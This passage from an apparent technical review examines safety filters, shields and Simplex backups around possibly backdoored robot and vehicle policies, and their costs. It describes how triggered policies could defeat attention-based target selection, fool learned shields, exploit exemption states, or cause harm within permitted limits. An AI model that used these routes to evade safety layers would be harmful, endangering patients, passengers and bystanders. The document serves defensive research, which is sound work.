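KnowS, the barrier filter of Park and colleagues, depends on the policy more directly. A robot arm has to touch the object it is supposed to pick up, so the filter must leave that object out of its list of obstacles. A separate vision model finds the objects and tracks their positions, but KnowS identifies the target from the policy's attention, internal values that indicate which parts of the image influence the network's output. It uses a single attention head, one of many that calculate attention in parallel. The object with the most attention for its size over recent frames becomes the target, and KnowS treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object is clearly ahead, it treats them all as obstacles.

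KnowS works well with a normal policy, and reading the attention takes only 0.8 ms. In simulations with moving obstacles, it had collisions in 27% of episodes on average across four groups of tasks, compared with 71% for a filter that fixed one obstacle's position at the start.

An attacker who backdoors the policy can influence which object loses its protection. If a trigger makes the arm reach for a glass vase, the attention will probably move to the vase too, because this attention head was chosen because it follows the object the arm approaches. The filter then removes the vase from its obstacle list and lets the arm hit it. An attacker who knows about KnowS could also train the policy to direct its attention to the vase. The filter would still treat the other objects as obstacles, so only one object loses protection at a time, but the attacker can choose the most valuable one.

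Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical margin, not a formal certificate, so it gives no strict guarantee even with a clean policy. They also say that its effectiveness depends on the quality of the policy, which is a serious limitation when the policy may be compromised. A safer design would use a model from another source to determine the target from the user's instruction, and would never remove people or fragile objects from the obstacle list.

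#### Training data, suppliers and learned shields

Shared training data threatens a safety layer only if part of the layer is learned. A stopping-distance rule has no training data, so its guarantee holds however the policy is poisoned. A layer that relies on a learned evaluator trained on the same poisoned data as the policy has no such guarantee.

A shared supplier is a risk for rule-based layers too, because an insider who can poison the policy may also be able to edit the rules. Separate processors don't help if both accept the same software update. Mohan and colleagues assume that trusted engineers install every update in person, which suits a power plant better than a fleet of robots that downloads a new policy every month. The guarantee still holds if the safety layer has its own update procedure and stays unchanged when the policy changes. This is practical because updates are usually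 meant to improve the policy, while the layer only has to keep the machine safe.

A learned shield can be unreliable even if it is clean. Wan and colleagues show how the risk can grow when a policy may try again after a rejection. Suppose the shield tests each command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* unsafe commands gets through is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. If the shield makes the same error on every command, repeated attempts don't raise the chance, but a designer can't rely on that. An attacker with a copy of the shield can avoid the need for repeated attempts by searching for an unsafe command that it accepts and training the policy to issue that command when the trigger appears.

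The guarantee therefore has to cover the whole set of permitted commands. Wan and colleagues prove that, if the attacker chooses optimally, the probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. These probabilities also add up over time. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so keeping the total risk to 1% per hour means keeping the risk per decision to about 3 in 10 million.

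Simplex modules and barrier filters with a correct model and full knowledge of the state meet this requirement because they calculate the permitted commands from the state. The exception is a barrier filter with a slack variable, because the policy's proposal influences how much violation the filter tolerates.

### Constraints trained into the policy

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to respect limits as it learns its task. Each unsafe event has a cost *c*, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

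E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ κ,

where γ is a discount factor, c_t is the cost at step *t*, and κ is a limit that the designers choose. This can make an ordinary policy considerably safer, but it doesn't create a barrier between the policy and the motors. The limit applies to an average over many episodes, not to each command. Suppose a collision costs 1, κ is 0.01, and a trigger that always causes a collision appears in one episode out of 10,000. Ignoring the discount, the triggered collisions add only 0.0001 to the average cost.

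The learned restraint is also stored in the same weights as the backdoor, and whoever controls the training controls both. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PNAct* that policies trained with safe reinforcement learning can carry backdoors that make them take unsafe actions when the trigger appears. Such training is still worthwhile because a clean policy will then need fewer corrections, but the safety case should not count it as protection against a backdoor.

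### What must be separate

For the guarantee to hold against a compromised controller, the safety layer needs its own:

- **Connection to the actuators.** Every command passes through the layer, and the policy's computer has no other route to the motors.
- **Computing resources.** The layer runs on separate hardware, or at least has processor time, memory access and a clock that the policy's software can't take away.
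- **Measurements.** Sensor data reach the layer without passing through the policy or its software, including a distance measurement that no learned model has processed.
- **Hazard list.** The policy has no influence on which objects count as obstacles, which limits apply, or how much violation the layer tolerates.
- **Backup controller.** It contains no part of the policy and, if it is learned, comes from different training data.
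- **Storage and updates.** Nobody can change the layer's code or settings by updating the policy.

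## Harmful behaviour that stays inside the safety limits

A safety layer that meets all these requirements still enforces only the constraints in its specification, so engineers need to estimate how much harm the controller can cause within those constraints to judge whether the layer protects enough.

### The worst permitted outcome

Residual harm is the worst outcome over all the trajectories that the safety layer permits. As before, let *S* be the safe set and A(x) the commands that keep the machine in *S* from state *x*. A trajectory is permitted if it starts in *S* and every command that the actuators carry out belongs to A(x). If H(τ) is the harm that a trajectory τ causes, the residual harm is

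R = max H(τ) over all permitted trajectories τ.

H includes everything people would count as harm, whether or not the specification mentions it. R depends on the machine, its surroundings and the safety layer, but not on the policy, so engineers can estimate it before they receive the policy. A particular backdoor may do far less damage than R, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know the triggered behaviour either, so R is the figure to plan for.

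A backdoored controller can cause serious harm even when the safety layer works perfectly. Suppose a hospital robot carries a blood thinner for the patient in room 12 and a painkiller for the patient in room 14, and a trigger makes it swap the deliveries. The robot keeps to walking pace, stays clear of everyone in the corridor and stops gently at each door, so its barrier function stays positive throughout. The safety layer has data on positions and speeds but not on prescriptions, so it never intervenes, and the patient in room 14 may suffer serious bleeding.

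Suppose a passenger with chest pain asks a driverless car to go to the nearest hospital. The triggered policy instead drives 15 km in the opposite direction at 50 km/h, keeping a safe distance from every other car. Driving there and back adds 36 minutes to the trip. The car stays within the limits of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because RSS defines when a car causes an accident, and no accident occurs.

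A robot arm can do more damage by dropping an object than by moving it. Suppose a limit keeps the arm's hand below 0.25 m/s while it carries a 2 kg glass jar one metre above the floor. At that speed, the jar has 0.06 joules of kinetic energy. If the policy opens the gripper, which the speed limit doesn't prevent, the jar hits the floor at 4.4 m/s with about 20 joules, more than 300 times as much.

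An attacker can also train a policy behind a safety filter with harm as the reward, which pushes it towards the most damaging behaviour that the filter permits. Training behind a filter can still be effective. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an agent that learned two simulated tasks behind a valid safety filter committed no safety violations and earned at least as much reward as the comparison methods.

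Defenders can run that training too, in simulation. The harm found this way is a lower bound on R, because a better search might find something worse. *Physical AI* describes a related technique called falsification, which searches for simulated disturbances that make a system fail. It also warns that such tests examine only the hazards their designers represented. For example, tests in a simulator that doesn't model prescriptions can't reveal the swapped medicine.

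### What each kind of protection leaves

The table compares six triggered behaviours with the protections described so far, assuming that each protection works as designed and that its specification covers collisions and motion limits.

| Triggered behaviour | Backup controller | Barrier filter | Written limits and rules | Synthesised shield | Redundant sensors | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
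| Sudden full throttle | Takes over while the machine can still stop | Reduces the acceleration near an obstacle | Cap speed and acceleration | Blocks it where a crash could follow | Keep the measured distance correct | Jolts, and high speed in open space |
| Slow deviation | Acts only at the edge of the recoverable region | Acts only near a constraint | Permit it | Acts only when a rule is at risk | Measure the position, but not where it should be | Failed tasks and errors up to the nearest constraint |
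| Wrong but permitted goal | Permits it | Permits it | Permit it unless a rule covers goals | Permits it unless a rule covers goals | No effect | All the harm of the wrong goal |
| Dropped object | Permits it | Permits it | Permit it unless a rule covers release | Permits it unless its model includes the gripper | Can measure the load's height | Broken load, injury to anyone below |
| Repeated stopping | Permits it | Permits it | Permit it | Permits it | No effect | Lost service, collisions from behind |
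| Hazard nobody specified | Permits it | Permits it | Permit it | Permits it | No effect | All the harm of that hazard |

**Sudden full throttle** is the behaviour that safety layers handle best, because it leads to a hazard that every specification includes. In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), a backdoored controller crashed its simulated car in all 20 triggered cases, while the clean controller braked in time. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a real test vehicle hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 triggered trials and in none without the trigger. In three of the eight collisions, it began to brake only in the last half second. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second reduces speed by only 3 m/s. A Simplex module or an RSS check with its own distance measurement would have required the vehicle to brake earlier.

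The safety layer's own correction can hurt people. If a bus accelerates at 3 m/s² until the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², a standing passenger may fall, even though the bus hits nothing. A jerk limit would make the change in acceleration more gradual but, as with the delivery robot, would lengthen the stopping distance.

**Slow deviation** succeeds because safety limits are usually much coarser than the precision a task needs. If a grasp tolerates an error of 1 cm and the nearest obstacle is 20 cm away, the hand can miss by many times that before the safety layer acts. A car that must stay within 1 metre of the lane centre can travel 0.9 metres off-centre for the whole journey. *SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested two backdoored robot policies whose triggered movements were designed to respect limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. The policies completed only about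 7% of simulated tasks when the trigger was present, compared with 92% to 95% without it.

Redundant sensors don't solve this problem. They can show exactly where the hand is, but the safety layer would need a second planner with access to the task to compute where the hand should be.

**A wrong but permitted goal** does not show up in the quantities that most layers check. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that grasps the wrong cup, which may raise no alarm in a monitor that checks the age of sensor readings, overheating and calibration. Each movement towards the wrong cup is as safe as one towards the right cup.

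A backdoored controller can drop an object with one ordinary gripper command. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, found that backdoored policies on two commercial industrial arms dropped or misplaced parts in 36 of 40 triggered runs but completed the task in 37 of 40 runs without the trigger. A collision constraint covers the arm and perhaps the object in its grip, but it usually stops covering the object once the gripper opens.

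**Repeated stopping** is hard to prevent because most safety layers fall back on stopping. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists stagnation among the triggered behaviours that researchers have demonstrated on physical robots. To forbid it, a layer would have to make the machine continue with the task, which is safe only if the layer includes a trusted controller that can perform the task. Repeated stopping interrupts service, and a vehicle that keeps braking may be hit from behind.

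Safety limits don't cover **hazards the designers overlooked**. *Physical AI* mentions a robot that mixes incompatible cleaning agents. Pouring from either bottle takes normal movement and force, but it is dangerous if the other agent is already in the bucket. Designers have to anticipate every such combination, because an attacker needs to find only one that they missed.

### Adding rules for the missing hazards

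Engineers can respond by adding constraints to the specification. Each new constraint only removes permitted trajectories, so R can't rise as long as the layer can still satisfy all its constraints together.

The most reliable additions replace a question about meaning with a measurement. The hospital robot could keep each medicine in a locked drawer that opens only when a scanner matches the drawer's label to the patient's wristband. In temporal logic, this is G(unlock → match). The layer doesn't need to interpret the prescription. A triggered policy can still delay the medicine, but it can't give it to the wrong patient. The lock and scanner have to be independent of the policy's software, like the rest of the layer.

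A rule could allow the gripper to open only when a distance sensor detects a surface less than 2 cm below the load. The jar would then land with about 0.4 joules of kinetic energy instead of 20. However, the arm could still put the jar in the wrong box, and the robot could not hand the jar to a person unless the designers wrote an exception, which would give a triggered policy another way to release the load.

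The car could compare its route with the destination the passenger confirmed. For example, the layer could intervene when the remaining road distance rises more than 2 km above its lowest value so far, which would take about 2.4 minutes of driving the wrong way at 50 km/h. The policy could still drive back and forth within the 2 km, so the rule also needs a time limit. When the car reaches either limit, it needs a backup that can drive to the hospital, because pulling over would leave the passenger on the roadside.

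These rules work for hazards that engineers can list in advance. A general-purpose robot faces too many hazards to list, so some researchers use language models to write the constraints. *Physical AI* describes RoboGuard, which protects robots that plan with a language model. Engineers supply general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which receives no user prompts, applies these rules to the current surroundings and writes temporal-logic constraints. For example, if a person is standing in a region called ground_21, the rule against harm becomes a ban on entering ground_21. Software then changes any plan that conflicts with the constraints.

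In tests against prompts written to make a robot misbehave, RoboGuard cut the attack success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%, and to between 2.5% and 5.2% when the attackers adapted to it. None of these attacks used a backdoor. RoboGuard needs complete rules and a correct description of the surroundings. It also checks only plans, so it would not prevent a policy from dropping a jar while carrying out an approved plan to move it.

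Another option is to check the task's progress. Sentinel, also described in *Physical AI*, combines a fast test for erratic actions with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is getting closer to its goal. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. A progress check might detect an arm moving smoothly towards the wrong box. It can't reverse a completed action, so it helps only if it runs faster than the harm develops.

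### Filters that take their constraints in words

Language-conditioned safety filters apply a written constraint directly to each command. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter to enforce instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle", so users can change the constraint without retraining the filter.

The method starts from a failure function *h*, which is negative in states that violate the constraint. For the bottle, *h* is the distance between the arm and the bottle minus the smallest distance allowed. The safety value of a state *s* is then

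V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state after action *a*. V(s) is the lowest value that *h* will reach if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, a violation is inevitable. Solving this equation exactly is impractical for a robot arm, so Tabbara and colleagues trained a neural network, the critic, to estimate the value of taking a proposed action and then acting as safely as possible. The critic also receives the written constraint.

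An action passes if the critic's estimate of its value is at least a small positive margin. Otherwise the filter samples alternatives, some from a policy trained for safety and some from random variations of the proposed action. It executes the passing alternative closest to the proposed action.

Tabbara and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks, with 50 scenes for each. In Safe Grab, the arm has to place a block in a goal region under a constraint not to touch one or two named objects, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. In Safe Wipe, it has to wipe away dirt under the same kind of constraint. In Stack Blocks, it has to stack three or four coloured blocks in a given order. The unfiltered controllers ignore the constraints, and in Stack Blocks the controller always reaches for the nearest block, which the researchers made sure was the wrong one.

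They ran two versions of the filter. One received the objects' true positions from the simulator, and the other received camera images and the text of the constraint.

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with true positions | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Safe Grab: episodes with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: steps the filter overrode | – | 8.8% | 18.4% |
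| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Safe Wipe: episodes with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe: steps the filter overrode | – | 19.4% | 12.5% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Three blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: steps the filter overrode | – | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Four blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 94% | 64% |
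| Four blocks: steps the filter overrode | – | 32.7% | 68.8% |

The filter performed worse with images in most cases. In Safe Grab it prevented no more collisions than before and completed fewer tasks, and in Safe Wipe it lost most of its protective effect. With four blocks, it overrode the controller on more than two-thirds of the steps and never completed a stack. The results with three blocks stayed about the same. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that their method loses spatial detail when it averages the image features into a single list of numbers.

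Even with true positions, the arm collided in nearly half of the episodes in both collision tasks. This is an improvement for a controller that merely ignores the constraint, but an attacker can get past the filter more often than chance by choosing a triggered behaviour that the critic tends to accept. A filter with this error rate therefore reduces accidents but doesn't give a useful upper limit on R. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot satisfies the constraint.

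The Stack Blocks results are most relevant to wrong but permitted goals, because a controller that always reaches for the wrong block resembles a triggered policy. The filter redirected this controller to the right blocks in about 80% of the episodes with three blocks. To do so, it steered the arm towards the correct block, which is part of the task. A filter that enforces goals therefore becomes a second controller that the defender has to trust with the task, whereas the usual advantage of a safety layer is that it is much simpler than the policy.

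The image-based version takes its image features from π0.5's vision-language encoder. If the robot's policy is a backdoored copy of π0.5, the filter needs its own encoder from a trusted source.

The filter had more trouble with new constraints. In another test, each Safe Grab scene contained two objects, and the constraint named one to avoid. The arm hit the named object 26% of the time and touched the other 74%, so the filter wasn't just avoiding both. With objects not seen in training, the arm hit the named one 52% of the time. The filter also can't handle a new type of constraint, such as "don't spill the soup", without further training.

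Training a filter for such a constraint requires a failure function, and "spilled" is much harder to express as a distance than "too close". Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could instead judge from images whether a constraint was violated. They showed eleven models 250 states that violated a constraint and 250 that didn't. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and 95.2% of the safe states. Two models recognised no violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6%, but it also reported a violation in 64.4% of the safe states. The researchers judged the models too unreliable and computed all the failure functions in their filter experiments from true positions, including those for the filter that used images.

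### Direct tests on backdoored policies

No published experiment appears to have put a backup controller, barrier filter or shield around a deliberately backdoored policy and measured the remaining harm. The proofs in the earlier sections cover specified hazards whatever the policy does, so the lack of experiments matters less for the proofs than for their assumptions and the harm they don't cover.

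The robot-arm study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. They conclude that the triggers bypass conventional dynamic safety filters, but their reported experiments don't include one. They base the claim on the argument that the triggered movements stay within joint, torque and force limits. Industrial arms have controllers that clip, reject or stop movements beyond their limits, and the triggered behaviour still succeeded in 90% of runs, which gives the claim some indirect support. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only ten runs for each combination of arm and task.

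The same study tested a defence that removes suspicious background objects from the camera image. With this defence, the robot completed the sorting task in all five triggered runs, compared with none when the researchers instead fine-tuned the policy on clean data. It could complement a safety layer because it can stop a drop or a wrong placement that the layer would permit. However, it assumes that the trigger is away from the objects the robot is handling.

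Other studies put safety layers around ordinary policies. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) ran each neural policy for 1,000 episodes of 5,000 steps. Without a shield, the policies violated their specifications in 7.9% of episodes on average, and with either of two shields there were none. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested backup controllers on a simulated rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. The retraining in their system could weaken a backdoor that causes unsafe commands, but a triggered policy that stays within the limits never causes a switch to the backup, so the system would have nothing to correct. Mohan and colleagues did test against a deliberate attacker, but the attacker used malware rather than poisoned weights.

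*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) provides evidence for barrier filters on legged robots that follow spoken or written directions. A humanoid robot carried out 15 instructions with each of four language-driven systems. It collided in all 60 runs without the safety architecture and in none of the 60 runs with it. The researchers switched off path planning as well as the barrier function in the unprotected runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the barrier function contributed. Sixty runs without a collision are also statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 5%.

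*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) shows why such studies need to measure harm separately from task success. It examined simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. When the simulator let agents slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes included a collision. When obstacles blocked their movement instead, a guard that blocks risky forward steps, makes an escape move and then returns control to the agent cut collision steps by 62% to 98% across five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. For a backdoored policy, researchers would also have to measure harm in episodes without collisions.

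Li and colleagues list unified runtime safety architectures and standardised evaluation among the open problems for vision-language-action models. A direct test of the harm that remains under a safety layer wouldn't need new methods. Researchers could run the same backdoored policy with and without the trigger, and with and without the safety layer, and record the damage in each run and the steps at which the layer intervened. The test needs backdoors that swap deliveries, drop loads or stop the robot repeatedly, as well as ones that violate the specified constraints, like those in Guo and colleagues' safe reinforcement learning policies. A working filter should block the constraint violations, so testing those alone would reveal little about the remaining harm.

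## What the protection costs: interventions, slower behaviour and forced stops

A safety layer runs all the time, so most of its corrections affect a policy that is behaving normally. These corrections make the machine drive more slowly, fail some tasks and sometimes stop in a bad place. If operators find this too annoying, they switch the layer off, as F-16 pilots did with some of the warning systems that came before automatic recovery.

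### How the margins add up

Engineers cannot know exactly what the policy will command, how well the brakes will work, how accurate a sensor reading is or what other people will do. A guarantee has to hold in the worst case for each of these, and each worst-case assumption removes states from the safe set.

Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres from an obstacle and can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². Each row of the table adds one worst case to those above it and gives the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time.

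| Worst case added | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m/s |
| The distance reading may be 0.2 m too long | 1.90 m/s |
| The pavement may slope downhill, which adds 0.25 m/s² to every acceleration | 1.64 m/s |
| The policy may command full acceleration until the next check, 0.1 s later | 1.45 m/s |
| The obstacle may be a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

In the last row, the robot must have stopped by the time the person reaches it. Its speed is then little more than a third of what it could be when approaching a post on level ground with a perfect sensor.

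With a backdoored policy, an attacker can make the four worst cases coincide, for instance by placing the sticker at the bottom of a ramp outside a school. The margin therefore can't be reduced on the grounds that the cases rarely coincide by chance. That argument could be made if accidents were the only concern, since four independent cases that each occurred 1% of the time would all coincide once in 100 million moments.

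On roads, the margins reduce how many cars a lane can carry. At 20 m/s, the RSS rule requires a gap of about 14 metres if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and 43 metres if it brakes at only 4 m/s². With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane can carry about 3,800 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 1,500 at the longer one.

Some of the lost freedom comes from simplifications in the mathematics and adds no safety. Oh and colleagues compare barrier functions for an inverted pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright while an unknown force pushes it. At 60 degrees, the motor can slow the fall at only about 0.84 rad/s² against gravity and the force, compared with 9 rad/s² near upright. Their hand-derived barrier function assumes the lowest deceleration at every angle, so it limits an upright pendulum to 0.98 rad/s. The true limit, calculated from the deceleration available over the whole swing,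 is about 3 rad/s. A barrier function learned by a neural network recovered nearly all of the safe set, but it lacks the hand-derived one's proof.

### Measuring the cost

Hobbs and colleagues list four quantities for comparing safety layers: how often the layer acts, how much it changes the command, how close to danger it acts, and how large a safe set it leaves. Robot experiments usually also measure task success. None of these measures is enough on its own.

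| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Overrides per hour, kilometre or control step | Whether an override was a slight correction or an emergency stop |
| Time under backup control | Seconds or steps in which the backup acts | What the interruption did to the task |
| Size of the correction | The squared difference between the policy's command and the executed one | A tiny correction that ruins a precise grasp |
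| Time available | How long the layer could still have waited | Anything but timing |
| Size of the safe set | How many states stay open to the policy | Whether the task needs those states |
| Task success, speed, throughput | The loss that users notice | Tasks outside the test |

Task success can fall sharply even when a filter rarely intervenes. In the block-placing test of Tabbara and colleagues, the filter that used true positions overrode fewer than 9% of the steps, yet task success fell from 100% to 60%.

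Two filters with the same purpose can perform very differently in practice, partly because their corrections differ in size. In Oh and colleagues' trials with a four-legged robot, the switching filter alternated abruptly between the walking policy and the fallback, and often kept the robot from making real progress. The barrier filter made much smaller corrections, and the robot kept walking.

All these comparisons require the same policy on the same task. A cautious filter around a good policy may intervene less often than a permissive filter around a bad one, and the raw rates would then make the cautious filter look more permissive.

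### Many needless interventions for each useful one

Suppose a car with a backdoored policy meets its trigger once in a million kilometres, and its safety layer intervenes needlessly once in 10,000 kilometres. These figures are invented but not absurd. Over a million kilometres, the layer makes 100 needless interventions and one that stops a triggered action, so about 99% of its interventions are needless. To make the two counts equal, engineers would have to cut needless interventions a hundredfold without letting the layer miss the trigger.

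Whether this is acceptable depends on how often a needless intervention causes a crash. If one in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the layer causes one crash for every ten triggered crashes it prevents, which is worthwhile. If one in 50 does, the layer causes two crashes for each one it prevents.

The layer is easier to justify when it also prevents ordinary mistakes. If a clean policy makes one dangerous error per 100,000 kilometres, the layer makes ten more useful interventions per million kilometres. For most operators, preventing these errors will justify the layer, and protection against backdoors is an added benefit.

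The ratio also makes it hard to tell from the intervention log whether a policy has a backdoor, since there is only one triggered event among a hundred others. An attacker can change the ratio by putting stickers along a city's main roads on a day they choose. If a car then passes one every 10 kilometres, triggered actions become a thousand times as common as needless interventions.

Acceptable error rates differ between machines. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, where a needless reopening wastes a few seconds but missing a person in the doorway is serious, with fighter aircraft, where an unnecessary recovery can ruin a mission. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of unwanted action that a single false-alarm rate would combine. A nuisance alert occurs when a system works as designed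 but acts needlessly, and the pilot can safely ignore it. An action that becomes hazardous unless the pilot steps in is a safety fault, and it needs a much stricter limit. By this distinction, a needless emergency stop on a motorway is a safety fault.

### The F-16's rule against interfering

The main requirements for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing needless interventions above recovering the aircraft.

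Experience with earlier warning systems supported this order. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had already put six manual warning systems on the F-16. Some warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and no warning can save an unconscious pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed after all six were installed. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off too.

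To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground in 1995 at many speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The team measured how much time was left when each recovery began, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds and did not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less time than that. Air Force Magazine reports that the finished system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. An aircraft descending at 150 metres a second would reach the 1.5-second limit 225 metres above the last point at which it could recover, and the system would act 38 to 120 metres above that point.

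An F-16 can act this late because it recovers by rolling level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). An aircraft that can't pull up as hard has to start earlier. With the wings already level, stopping a descent of 50 m/s takes about 32 metres of height at 5 g and 128 metres at 2 g, and the autopilots of small civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g. LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental version for such aircraft and found that letting the system choose among several escape paths made up for much of the weaker pull-up. They reported few nuisance activations, including in flight at 500 feet, and successful recoveries in re-creations of real accidents, but also critical deficiencies in the software. The tests lasted only 61.3 flight hours, and even if no nuisance activations had occurred in that time, the result would be consistent with a rate of one every 20 hours.

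Several sources report that Auto GCAS has saved aircraft and pilots, but their totals differ. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL also says that the kind of crash it is designed to prevent causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that it can prevent 98% of them. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over the Nevada test range. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to fly it.

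It is hard to decide what counts as a save. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, based on a preset altitude. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves between 2016 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counts one. None of these tallies includes needless pull-ups, so the ratio of useful to needless interventions can't be calculated from them.

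Auto GCAS's exceptions would be risky to copy for an untrusted policy. To avoid interfering, the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its angle of attack is too high, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers or turn the system off. A pilot normally has no reason to abuse these exceptions, but a triggered policy could slow the aircraft until the protection lapses and then dive. Designers therefore have to treat entry into an exempt state as a separate hazard and prevent the policy from operating the mode switch.

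### Handing control back: Neural Simplex

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. But in the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the Neural Simplex Architecture in 2019, noted that there had been little work on switching back and none on correcting the advanced controller while the backup was in control.

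Their decision module applies a stricter condition for returning control to the neural controller than for taking it away. In one version, it simulates the neural controller for several steps and returns control only if no new switch would follow. In the other, it returns control only when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s uses the second version. At full speed, the backup takes over when the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and control returns once every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching back and forth.

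While the backup drives, the neural controller keeps proposing commands that are not executed. The software simulates each proposal for one step, gives it a large penalty if it would have forced a switch, and retrains the network on the result. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs and stayed in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds, longer than the original network's average run on its own. The team then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points.

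| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The 71,000 retraining updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, because they focused on situations the rover had mishandled.

The second test used an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and must keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. No command can remove insulin already delivered, so the backup turns the pump off, and it must do so well before glucose falls too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested on its own afterwards, the retrained controller issued no unrecoverable commands in 1,000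 runs, while the original had issued at least one in every run.

These are strong results for a badly trained controller, which errs often and so supplies plenty of examples, but a backdoored policy that meets its trigger once in a million kilometres supplies almost none. Handing control back to the policy is also harder. If the module simulates the policy on predicted positions and speeds, the simulation leaves out the sticker, so the policy behaves well there and regains control while the real sticker is still in view. The distance rule avoids this error because it doesn't depend on what the policy would do.

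Later designs mostly still return control to the learned policy after an intervention, but they no longer retrain it. Neither Black-Box Simplex nor the 2025 method of Maderbacher and colleagues changes the policy. Keeping the policy fixed makes sense when its origin is unknown, because a network that keeps learning in service has to be tested again after each change, and anyone who can alter its surroundings can influence what it learns.

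### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* disputes the common view that safety filters must reduce performance. Its theorem concerns a perfect filter, which leaves a command unchanged if it keeps the machine in the largest possible safe set and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

The best reward achievable with the filter equals the best reward achievable by any safe policy, meaning one that never leaves the safe set. This is because the filter turns every policy's commands into those of some safe policy and leaves safe policies unchanged. If a policy run through the filter is within ε of the best filtered reward, the policy and filter together are therefore within ε of the best safe policy in the real environment. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter.

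In the paper's two tests, a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter checked each command by simulating a stop. It allowed no violations, and on the circle task the car ended with more reward than with unfiltered training. A second filter relied on a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods.

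The result is convincing within its conditions, but they are demanding:

- **The filter is perfect.** The simulated car has too many variables for exact Hamilton-Jacobi methods, so the experiments used learned approximations.
- **The rules stay the same.** The dynamics, the rewards and the filter may not change over time, and every run has to start in the safe set.
- **The same filter runs in training and in use.** The policy learns how the filtered machine behaves.
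- **Training runs to convergence.** The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

The theorem also compares the result only with other safe policies. A task that can't be done safely remains undone.

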